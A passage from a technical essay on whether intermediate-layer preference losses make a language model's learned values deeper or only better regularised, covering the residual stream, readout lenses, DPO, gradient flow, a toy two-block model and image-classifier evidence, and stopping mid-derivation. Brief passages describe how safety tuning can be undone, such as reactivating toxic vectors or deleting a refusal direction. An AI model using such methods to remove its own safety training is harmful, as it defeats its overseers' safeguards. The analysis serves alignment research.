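# Does supervising a network's intermediate layers make learned values deeper, or only better regularised?

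## What "deeper" could mean, and the three answers on offer

Deep supervision means training a neural network with extra losses at intermediate layers in addition to the loss at its output. Each extra loss, or auxiliary loss, scores a prediction made from the middle of the network, and engineers usually discard the parts that made the prediction once training ends. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's answer lies from the wanted one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix what it computes, to bring the loss down. In general form,

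$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_{m} \alpha_m L_m ,$$

where $L_m$ is the auxiliary loss at layer $m$ and $\alpha_m$ is a coefficient that the experimenter chooses for it.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, proposed the method for image classifiers, where the intermediate prediction was a guess at the picture's label. A few researchers, including Kojima (2024) in *Intermediate direct preference optimization*, have since tried it on language models with a loss that expresses human preferences. A preference taught at the middle layers as well as at the output might become a more basic part of how the model works. Or the extra losses might only smooth the training and leave a slightly better but otherwise ordinary model. To tell these apart, we need to know roughly how a language model computes its output and decide what "deeper" means.

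### Layers, the residual stream and readouts

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. At first the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which works on each position separately.

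Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. If $h_\ell$ is the vector on entry to layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

and the vector at the top of the stack is $h_\ell$ plus everything that layer $\ell$ and the layers above it add. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A preference written at layer 6 could therefore reach the output intact, or layer 20 could cancel it.

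At the top, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, vectors with 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

A readout is a map from an intermediate layer's vector to next-token probabilities. The simplest one applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate layer, although the matrix wasn't designed for that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this readout, called the logit lens, in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, early layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and by the middle layers the prediction was often close to the final one. After "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate layer's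 top prediction was "million", though the text continued with "billion". Nostalgebraist cautions that the lens recovers only part of what the vector contains.

The logit lens relies on all layers using the same coordinates, and often they do not. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured how far its average predictions stray from the model's final ones. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family was 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a linear map and a shift to the vector, both learned separately for each layer to match the model's final output. The newer Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*,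 replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on the output, but its results are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

These details matter for deep supervision because an auxiliary loss on next-token probabilities also needs a readout. With the logit lens, the loss pushes the middle layer towards the coordinates of the output. A readout with its own weights can learn part of that mapping itself, so the layer beneath it may change less. Two experiments that both "supervise layer 16" may therefore affect it quite differently.

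### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Pretraining teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, including text its makers would not want it to produce. Safety tuning then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and favour acceptable answers. Much of this tuning relies on preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ (for "winning") that a human or automated judge preferred, and a response $y_l$ (for "losing") that the judge rejected.

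The older way of using such pairs has several stages. Engineers fine-tune the model on good examples, collect judgements on pairs of its answers, fit a separate reward model to those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises

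$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. It is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$.

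Rafailov and colleagues derive the ratios by assuming that each response has a hidden reward, and that a judge chooses $y_w$ with probability $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. For the model that best trades reward against closeness to the reference, a response's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the model's own probabilities take the place of the reward.

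At the start of training, the model equals its reference copy, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. The update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

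Every probability in the formula comes from the model's final layer. Two models that give the same probabilities to the same responses therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. A preference loss at layer $m$ uses the same formula but replaces the final probabilities with those from a readout at layer $m$, so it does constrain how the model computes its answer, at least up to that layer.

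### Four kinds of depth, and the everyday one

Researchers use "deep" and "shallow" for several properties of safety tuning that have little to do with one another.

Layer depth is how early in the stack the network computes a learned behaviour. A deeper behaviour begins further from the output, with more layers left to build on it. This usage is a little awkward, since "deep in the network" often means near the output.

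Token depth is how far into a response safety tuning still changes the model's probabilities. It refers to positions in the response, not layers of the network. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a large change at the start can account for much of the reduction in loss, and ordinary safety tuning acts mainly on the first few tokens.

Spread is the number of separate components a behaviour depends on, such as layers, attention heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream. Researchers can measure it by removing components and seeing how quickly the behaviour fails. Persistence is how much further training or internal change the behaviour can survive. Of the four properties, persistence matters most to anyone worried about tampering, and it is tempting to infer it from the other three.

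An experiment on toxic language shows why the inference is unsafe. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less abusive. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse dropped from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers had already found vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote insults and obscenities, and DPO left these practically unchanged. The training had instead spread a small offset over many layers, which steered the residual stream away from the regions that activate those vectors. The researchers easily brought the toxic output back by reactivating the vectors. GPT-2 medium is small and old, and the result may not hold for larger models, but this one case is enough to show that a change can spread across many layers without being persistent.

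For people outside the field, a deeply held value is instead one that guides a person in new situations. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the user's value will recommend any doctor who explains well, while one that has learned the coincidental pattern will recommend family doctors.

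Their benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user might, for example, always take the option that avoids harm and uses formal language over the option that serves justice and uses informal language. The test then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user will follow the value or the style. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Telling the models to go by the value helped, but not enough to reach 50%. All the examples were in the prompt and no weights changed, so the result concerns how models infer a user's values and is at most suggestive about what preference training puts into the weights.

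As long as value and style vary together in preference training data, we can't tell from more data of the same kind which of them a model has learned, because it could score well on held-out preference pairs by learning either.

### Three readings of a gain

Suppose someone adds preference losses at intermediate layers, and the model does better than one trained on the output loss alone. There are three ways to interpret the improvement.

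(a) The extra losses help optimisation. They give the lower layers a more direct training signal, so the network more easily reaches the same solution that ordinary training would have reached with more steps or better settings.

(b) Supervising the intermediate layers acts as a regulariser, which is anything in training that improves performance on new data by restricting what the network can fit. On this reading, the network learns the same kind of solution as it would without that supervision, but the solution generalises a little better.

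(c) Changed representation. The network computes the preference in different places or by different features, and the behaviour depends on the change.

| Reading | Training speed | Test performance | Internal structure | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Optimisation | Faster | Equal once ordinary training has run its course | Same layers, same features | Same |
| (b) Regularisation | Not necessarily faster | Somewhat better, with no better fit to the training pairs | Same layers, same kind of features | Little change |
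| (c) Changed representation | No clear prediction | Better or worse | Behaviour depends on different layers or features | Could rise or fall |

All three answers go back to the beginnings of the method, and more than one can be true of the same experiment. Lee and colleagues reported in 2014 that their networks converged faster, described the extra losses as "a kind of feature regularization" that cut test error but not necessarily training error, and argued that the hidden layers learned more discriminative features. In a 2025 retrospective talk, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues attributed the benefit to strong regularisation in relatively shallow networks and, in deeper ones, to relief from vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades as it passes back to earlier layers.

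Changed representation is the reading closest to the hope behind "deeper values", and also the easiest to accept too soon. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained layer 6 of a language model directly, through the model's own output matrix, with a reward for correct reasoning. The layer's vectors came to resemble those of the final layers, but some resemblance was to be expected because the reward reached layer 6 through a matrix that fits final-layer vectors. When the training went on too long, the model got worse at predicting text. Similarly, finding a preference at a supervised layer with a readout is weak evidence of deeper values, because the loss put the preference there and the layers above may not use it.

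Better evidence comes from removing the new representation and checking whether the behaviour disappears too. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on a model trained without intermediate losses. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its conduct improved in the same situations without the interruption, and representations of concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its middle layers. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

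A finding of that kind would also show that a preference loss had changed the representation, but not whether the change would last. If later layers come to rely on a preference computed early, further training may have more to undo, but if the early layer becomes the only place that computes it, one small change there could remove it. Regularisation could also make a value deeper in the everyday sense, without changing its layer depth, if restricting what the model could fit led it to learn the value instead of the coincidence. But the restriction could equally favour the coincidence, where that is the simpler pattern to learn. Finding out which had happened would require a test that separates the two, such as the benchmark of Ashkinaze and colleagues.

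## What a loss at an intermediate layer does to the weights

Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change as each weight increases, and each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts from the loss and works back through everything that contributed to it. The layers above an intermediate prediction don't contribute to it, so an auxiliary loss on that prediction cannot train them directly.

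### One training step

Take a transformer with $N$ layers and an auxiliary loss $L_m$ that reads the residual stream just after layer $m$. That vector is $h_{m+1}$, the input to the next layer, and the final vector is

$$h_{N+1} = h_{m+1} + \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} F_i(h_i).$$

The step begins with a preference pair passing through the model, which gives two DPO losses, $L_{\text{output}}$ at the top of the stack and $L_m$ after layer $m$. Kojima weighted the two losses 0.9 and 0.1. Backpropagation then computes the gradient for the weights $\theta_k$ of each layer $k$:

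$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \theta_k} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial \theta_k} + \alpha_m \dfrac{\partial L_m}{\partial \theta_k} & \text{if } k \le m, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial \theta_k} & \text{if } k > m. \end{cases}$$

(With Kojima's weighting, the output term also carries a factor of 0.9.) The readouts have weights of their own, which complicates the picture slightly.

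| Weights | Gradient from the output loss | Gradient from the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to $m$ | Yes | Yes |
| Layers $m+1$ to $N$ | Yes | None |
| Output matrix | Yes | Only if the intermediate readout shares it |
| Separate intermediate readout | None | Yes |

The upper layers still change under deep supervision, because the output loss keeps training them and their input is now different. Keeping this loss on matters. When Tan and colleagues rewarded layer 6 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, they turned the output loss off for the first part of training, so the layers above stayed the same while their input changed. After 70 such steps, followed by ordinary training, the model averaged 9.9 on four mathematics benchmarks, down from 47.4 before any training.

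Supervising several layers also shifts training towards the lower layers. In Kojima's 32-layer model with losses at layers 11 and 22, the lowest 11 layers get gradient from three losses, the next 11 from two, and the top 10 from the output loss alone. *Telescopic Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in a model trained to predict text from every depth. Each training step supervised one randomly chosen depth as well as the full model, and a layer received the extra gradient only when the chosen depth was at or above that layer.

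When several gradients reach the same weights, they add up, and they can conflict. Li and Chen (2020), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives*, argue that this conflict is one reason auxiliary losses often do little to improve image classifiers. A similar conflict may occur in language models. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, trained Llama models to produce usable predictions at early layers, which makes text generation faster. Applying a loss at every layer on every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so they rotated the losses among the layers or introduced them gradually, starting with the later layers.

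### Early layers already receive a gradient

Part of the original case for deep supervision was that it counters vanishing gradients. In a network without residual connections, the gradient is multiplied once for each layer it passes through on its way back to an early layer. If each layer halved the gradient, 20 layers would shrink it to about a millionth of its size. An auxiliary loss halfway up the network gives the early layers a gradient that has passed through fewer layers.

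Residual connections largely remove this problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, differentiated the sum for the final vector and obtained

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial h_{m+1}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial h_{N+1}} \Big( I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{m+1}} \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} F_i(h_i) \Big).$$

The identity matrix $I$ carries the gradient at the top of the stack straight down to layer $m$, however small the weights in between. The sum could in principle cancel it, but He and colleagues think this is unlikely across a whole batch of examples. They also tested the effect of interfering with the direct path in a 110-layer image classifier, which had an error rate of 6.61% with that path unaltered. When they halved the signal on every skip connection, the network failed to train properly. When they halved the layers'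 own outputs as well, it trained, but the error rose to 12.35%.

In transformers, the argument depends on where the normalisation sits. Normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard spread. A pre-norm transformer normalises only each layer's input copy of the stream, not the stream itself, so the direct path stays open. According to *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), this has become the standard design for deep transformers. A post-norm transformer normalises the stream after every addition. *KiteNorm* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much gradient one such normalisation lets through, and the bound falls as the standard deviation of the vector's entries rises. In the simplified analysis of *SpanNorm* (2026), each layer normalises the stream twice, and each normalisation divides the gradient by that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1.1,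 about 1% of the gradient would remain after 24 layers.

So deep supervision may still help post-norm models by relieving vanishing gradients, but that's a weak reason to expect gains from it in most current language models. *SpanNorm* finds a different weakness in deep pre-norm models, whose residual stream grows so large that the late layers change it very little. An auxiliary loss at a middle layer gives those late layers no gradient.

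An auxiliary loss can still affect the weights where gradients flow freely, because it measures a different error. Suppose the full model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, but the readout at layer $m$ ranks it incorrectly. The gradient of the output loss is then nearly zero, while the gradient of the auxiliary loss is large. The auxiliary loss therefore trains the lower layers to produce the correct ranking by layer $m$, even if the upper layers were already producing it reliably.

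### How much the readout absorbs

Whether the lower layers respond in that way depends on the readout. For a loss on next-token probabilities, a readout that is a single matrix $W$ sends the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L_m}{\partial h_{m+1}} = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

to the layer's vector, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Each row of $W$ is the direction associated with one token. The training step therefore moves the vector towards the correct token's direction and away from the directions of the other tokens, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A preference loss combines many such terms, with the opposite sign for the rejected response.

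If $W$ is the model's own output matrix, these are the directions that the final layer uses, so a shared readout pulls the middle layer towards the output's format. Small details of the readout also affect performance. Tan and colleagues left out the normalisation that usually precedes the output matrix, and Qwen3-4B scored 36.9 on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 32.3 when the normalisation was included.

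The auxiliary loss can also influence the output by changing a shared readout matrix. Elhoushi and colleagues wanted this, so that the matrix would learn to decode the early layers too. Kojima's set-up probably ruled it out. The trainable weights were small additions to the attention and feed-forward matrices, so if the shared readout was the model's own output matrix, it stayed fixed and only the layers could adapt.

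Separate heads adapt to the layers they read. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024), intermediate heads initialised as copies of the output matrix did better at first, but randomly initialised heads soon overtook them.

In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied how a head's fit affects the features beneath it. They break each change in the features into a slowly varying factor, a direction that the head determines, and the gap between the head's prediction and the correct answer. When the head already predicts well, the gap is small and the features receive little gradient. In their experiments, mostly on image classifiers, the features stayed almost stable when they first trained the head alone until it stopped improving, but moved far and in unpredictable directions when they started with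 a random head. The order of training can therefore change the result even with the same layer and kind of head.

Training the head alone can lower the loss only so far, because a head can't recover information that the layer lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 20-layer model trained with other researchers' method to predict from only three depths. At layer 5, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the prediction leaves open) was 1,412. Retraining the head alone reduced this to 177, still about six times the perplexity of a model whose layers had also learned to predict from that depth. For preferences, the effect on a middle layer depends on how much information about them it already contains. If a simple head can tell preferred responses from rejected ones at layer 16 before preference training, the auxiliary loss can fall a long way without changing the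 layer much.

A shared readout makes the layer change more, but the output loss may have caused much of that change anyway. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of intermediate losses with the gradient that ordinary training would have sent to the same layers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, readouts that copied the final output matrix scored 0.70, separately trained ones 0.52 and random ones 0.32. These figures may not hold for preference training, because the model had only 40 million parameters and was learning to predict text, with no gradient passing between its groups of layers.

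Forcing a layer into the output's format can also reduce accuracy. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2019) added auxiliary classifiers to an 18-layer residual network for images. Simple classifiers lowered the final output's accuracy by 1.17 percentage points, while more complex ones, built from the same kind of blocks as the network, raised it by 0.60. According to Li and Chen, a simple classifier requires early features to separate the categories as late features do, at the expense of the detail that later layers need. If that is right, the classifiers that help most are the ones that leave the early layers freest to keep their own format, which fits poorly with the hope that the loss will rewrite those layers.

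### A model with two blocks

A very small model shows what an auxiliary loss does to the division of labour between layers. It has an early block and a late block, and a single preference pair to learn. The early block adds $a_1$ to the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, and the late block adds $a_2$, so the final margin is $M = a_1 + a_2$. Both start at zero. The output loss is $\log(1 + e^{-M})$, which is the DPO loss with $M$ in place of the scaled difference between the two log-ratios. The auxiliary loss reads the stream between the blocks and depends only on $a_1$. A squared penalty on each block stands in for whatever keeps training close to the original weights. With Kojima's weighting, training minimises

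$$0.9\log(1+e^{-M}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-a_1}) + 0.05\,a_1^2 + 0.05\,a_2^2 .$$

Without the auxiliary term, and with the output loss at full weight, nothing distinguishes the blocks and each contributes 1.064. With it, setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$a_2 = 9\,\sigma(-M), \qquad a_1 = 9\,\sigma(-M) + \sigma(-a_1),$$

so the early block ends up ahead by exactly $\sigma(-a_1)$, about 0.234. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with a penalty of $0.2\,a_1^2$ on the early block, which makes early change four times as costly.

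| Penalty on early block | Auxiliary loss | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Margin $M$ | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05\,a_1^2$ | No | 1.064 | 1.064 | 2.128 | 50% |
| $0.05\,a_1^2$ | Yes | 1.185 | 0.951 | 2.136 | 55% |
| $0.2\,a_1^2$ | No | 0.358 | 1.431 | 1.789 | 20% |
| $0.2\,a_1^2$ | Yes | 0.430 | 1.326 | 1.756 | 24% |

When both blocks are equally hard to change, the auxiliary loss moves the preference earlier and leaves the output almost unchanged. Both versions prefer the right response with a probability of 89.4%, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Results from real models are roughly consistent with this. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of models that apply the same layers repeatedly, reports that moderately increasing the weight on intermediate losses can improve early predictions while largely preserving the final ones. Kojima measured how strongly each layer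 favoured the preferred responses and found a peak at layer 22, the supervised layer, and a smaller rise at the output.

Whether the auxiliary loss spreads a preference across blocks or concentrates it depends on where ordinary training had put it. We can measure spread by removing whichever block contributes more and seeing how much margin remains. In the upper half of the table, the auxiliary loss reduces the remaining margin from 1.064 to 0.951 because it unbalances an even split. In the lower half, it raises the remaining margin from 0.358 to 0.430 because ordinary training had put most of the preference in the late block. To predict the effect on a real model, we'd need to know where in the network its safety tuning is before adding any auxiliary loss.

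If both blocks write their contributions along the same direction in the residual stream, the final vector contains $(a_1 + a_2)$ times that direction. Deleting that direction from the stream then removes the whole margin in all four rows. The preference can therefore move earlier and spread more evenly over the blocks without becoming harder to remove. This case is plausible because refusal in real chat models depends heavily on a single direction. A shared output matrix might encourage it, because both losses then reward movement along the same token directions. If the blocks instead wrote along two perpendicular directions, deleting one would leave the other block's contribution intact, but nothing in the auxiliary loss rewards that arrangement.

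The two-block model leaves out a lot. Its late block can't respond to what the early block writes, whereas a real layer can amplify or cancel an early contribution. Contributions in the model also keep their size as they move up the network. In a real transformer, the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth and each layer normalises its input, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, so an early contribution of fixed size makes up less and less of what later layers read.

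The intermediate readout is also fixed. A trainable one could multiply $a_1$ by a factor $c$ and lower the auxiliary loss without any change to the block. At $a_1 = 1.064$, raising $c$ from 1 to 5 cuts the auxiliary loss's gradient on the early block by about 90%, and most of the shift in the table would disappear. The model also learns only one pair and isn't tested on new data, so it can't show whether an auxiliary loss acts as a regulariser.

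## What deep supervision did in image and language models

For a decade, researchers disagreed about why deep supervision helped image classifiers. Lee and colleagues observed that a classifier does better when its input features already separate the categories. They reasoned that the accuracy of a simple classifier attached to a hidden layer therefore measures the quality of that layer's features, and that training can improve those features directly. They attached such a classifier to every hidden layer of a convolutional network, which recognises patterns by sliding small filters across a picture. To keep the extra losses from dominating training, they switched each one off once it fell below a threshold.

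### Side branches in image classifiers

The method lowered test error on all four image collections tested. The table compares the deeply supervised network with Network in Network, an earlier design whose layer types it reuses and whose size it matches.

| Images | Test error, Network in Network | Test error, deep supervision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.47% | 0.39% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.35% | 1.92% |
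| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 categories) | 10.41% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 categories) | 35.68% | 34.57% |

On MNIST, the deeply supervised network classified eight more of the 10,000 test digits correctly than the ordinary network did. Both had training error close to zero, so the difference was in how well they classified new digits. With only 500 training digits, Lee and colleagues report a gain of 26%, although that comparison also changed the type of classifier.

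Their evidence for better features was much weaker. They ran one picture from each CIFAR-10 category through both networks, displayed the strongest 30% of the first layer's responses, and judged those from the deeply supervised network more intuitive. They also found that the first layer's gradient varied 4.55 times as much in the deeply supervised network as in the ordinary one. But the gradient is a training signal, so this is weak evidence about what the layer learned to compute.

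They considered the objection that features which classify well at an early layer may not be the best ones for the output. They replied that if layer $m$ already classifies well, the layers above can copy its features unchanged and classify equally well. This shows that the final accuracy can at least match layer $m$'s, but not that the upper layers can do as much with those features as with features learned without supervision at that layer. To fill that gap, the analysis assumes that the two objectives share the same best weights.

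The other early reason for deep supervision was to get useful gradients to the lower layers. GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 network, had two side branches for this purpose, each a small classifier. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, used the size of the gradient to decide where to place a branch. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers for 10 to 50 steps using only the output loss, then attached a branch where the average gradient fell below $10^{-7}$, which was after the fourth layer. The branch's loss started with a weight of 0.3, which fell to zero by the end of training.

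On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 categories, the branch reduced the error from 34.7% to 33.8%. The comparison isn't clean, because the network without a branch started from the weights of a smaller trained network, while the one with a branch started from random weights. Wang and colleagues described the branch as a form of regularisation that leads to better solutions. The auxiliary loss had faded away by the end of training, so any benefit it gave must have lasted after it was gone. This is a mild kind of persistence, because the data and the output loss stayed the same throughout and nothing in the training worked against what the network had learned from the branch.

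Szegedy and Vanhoucke, two of GoogLeNet's designers, later changed their minds about what its side branches do. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) compared training with and without a side branch on a successor to GoogLeNet. The two accuracy curves were practically identical until both networks had become accurate. The network with the branch pulled ahead only near the end of training, and it levelled off slightly higher. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two branches did not harm final accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's values across a batch of examples, to the side branch raised the main output's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. (Li and Chen later cite this 0.4 as the gain from having side branches at all, but it is the gain from normalising one.) The paper concluded that the idea of branches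 helping low-level features to develop was "most likely misplaced" and that the branches act as a regulariser.

### What the regulariser conclusion leaves open

The matching curves are good evidence that the branch didn't mainly help optimisation in that network. If it had mainly relieved weak gradients, the network with the branch should have learned faster from the start, and the one without it should have caught up later. Szegedy and colleagues instead saw the two learn equally fast at first, with the branch helping only later. This needn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who chose a network whose gradients demonstrably vanished. Szegedy's network probably didn't have that problem, since it learned just as fast without a branch.

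Removing the lower branch supports a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. The upper branch remained, and its gradient still reached every layer beneath it, including those the lower branch used to train. The result shows that a second branch was redundant, but not that the low-level features would have been the same with no branch at all.

The argument from batch normalisation is partly circular. Szegedy and colleagues found that normalising the branch helps, and they take this both as support for the branch being a regulariser and as weak support for batch normalisation being one. But normalisation may also help by making the branch a better classifier, which then sends the shared layers a more useful gradient.

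A more direct test of regularisation is whether performance on new data improves without a better fit to the training data. Lee and colleagues' MNIST result shows this pattern, as do two later methods that extend deep supervision. In Li and Chen's method, the branches and the main output also learn to match one another's predictions. On ImageNet, their two deepest networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on the training images but more accurate on the validation images.

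In *Contrastive Deep Supervision*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced the classification loss at the intermediate layers with a contrastive loss, which rewards a layer for giving similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture (with different colours, for instance) and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. An 18-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-100 had a higher final training loss than the ordinary network (0.025 against 0.005) but also a higher test accuracy (80.84% against 77.45%). With a 50-layer network, accuracy stayed between 80.99% and 81.31% whether the extra losses were placed at shallow layers, deep layers or evenly spaced ones. If the benefit depended on changing one particular layer, accuracy would probably have varied more with placement.

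Regularisation has decent support in image models. It can't be a complete alternative to changed representation, although it is often treated as one. The side branch is absent at test time, so any difference it makes to the final answer must come from changes in the layers it shared with the main network, or in the layers above, which adapted in response. How the features differ, and whether the improvement depends on any particular one of them, remains open. Szegedy and colleagues compared accuracies and didn't examine the representations, so their experiment can't distinguish a network that computes the same features a little more cleanly from one that computes the category in a different place.

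### When early layers must give the final answer

The best evidence that auxiliary losses alter representations comes from cases where they do harm. When Huang and colleagues, who designed the 2018 image network MSDNet, attached classifiers to intermediate layers, the final classifier became less accurate. Li and Chen recount that the loss of accuracy grew as the classifiers moved earlier. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the early classifiers disrupting the gradual build-up from edges and colours to objects, and Li and Chen adopted that explanation. A plain regulariser could also do harm if it were too strong, but the dependence on position fits the disruption explanation well.

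Li and Chen's own experiments show a milder pattern. With elaborate branches built to protect the early layers from this interference, plain deep supervision lowered the error of all seven networks they tried on CIFAR-100. The gains ran from 0.13 to 1.24 percentage points, and the smallest was well within the variation between runs. On ImageNet, four networks improved by 0.12 to 0.38 points. On person re-identification, where a network has to find the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras, the share of searches with a correct first result fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points in three of four tests.

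Adding the loss that makes the branches agree produced much larger gains. Plain deep supervision reduced a 32-layer network's error from 30.31% to 30.17%, while adding this loss reduced it to 27.40%. Even with the loss, adding a branch at an earlier layer of an 18-layer ImageNet network erased about a third of the improvement from two later branches.

Zhang and colleagues argue that classification losses bias the early layers towards the training task, at the expense of general features useful for other tasks. If so, a network trained this way should do worse when moved to another task. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet and then used it as the starting point for two systems that locate objects in photos. Plain deep supervision raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 75.30% to 75.37%, while the two systems' detection scores fell from 37.4 to 37.3 and from 36.5 to 36.3. These drops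 are consistent with the argument but too small to be strong evidence for it. The contrastive loss did better on both tasks, with 78.25% on ImageNet and detection scores of 38.3 and 37.3. However, its intermediate heads contain convolutional layers of their own, which may shield the layers beneath them, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole improvement.

Other uses of deep supervision also suggest that it works best when the intermediate target suits the layer. In their 2025 retrospective, Lee and colleagues cite networks that outline organs and nodules in medical images, where each level can produce its own rough outline. They also cite the object detector YOLOv7, whose auxiliary heads learn from coarser labels than its main head does.

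It is less clear which layers human preferences suit. Judging whether an answer is acceptable means considering the whole answer, so it is more like recognising an object than detecting an edge. But the middle layers of a large language model already represent fairly abstract concepts, such as honesty, so preferences may suit them much better than "Siberian husky" suits the second layer of an image classifier. If so, supervision on preferences should do the most damage at the lowest layers and may do little in the middle ones.

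A loss of information would explain the harm more precisely. Wang, Ni and colleagues argued this in 2021 for networks trained one block at a time, when they introduced a method called InfoPro. Suppose the texture of a bird's feathers could identify its species, but only after several more layers of processing. A simple classifier attached to an early block can't use the texture, so the early loss doesn't reward the block for keeping it, and training may replace it with something the classifier can use at once. Later blocks receive the picture only through the earlier ones, so they can't recover the texture.

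InfoPro adds a second term to each block's loss that rewards the block for keeping enough information to reconstruct its input. The InfoPro paper supports its argument with decoders trained to estimate how much information survives in image classifiers.

In ordinary deep supervision, the output loss reduces this kind of waste by training the early layers to keep whatever the later layers use. How well this works depends on the relative weights of the losses. To isolate the effect of the auxiliary losses, one has to stop the output loss from training the early layers.

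### Language models trained by local losses alone

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, did this for text. They wanted to train one model on several loosely connected computers without sending gradients between them. They divided a transformer into two or four blocks of equal depth and gave each block except the last its own auxiliary head, which predicted the next token. The last block kept the model's real output. Activations passed up the stack as usual, but no gradient passed from one block to the one below.

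For a layer $k$ in block $b$, the gradient is then

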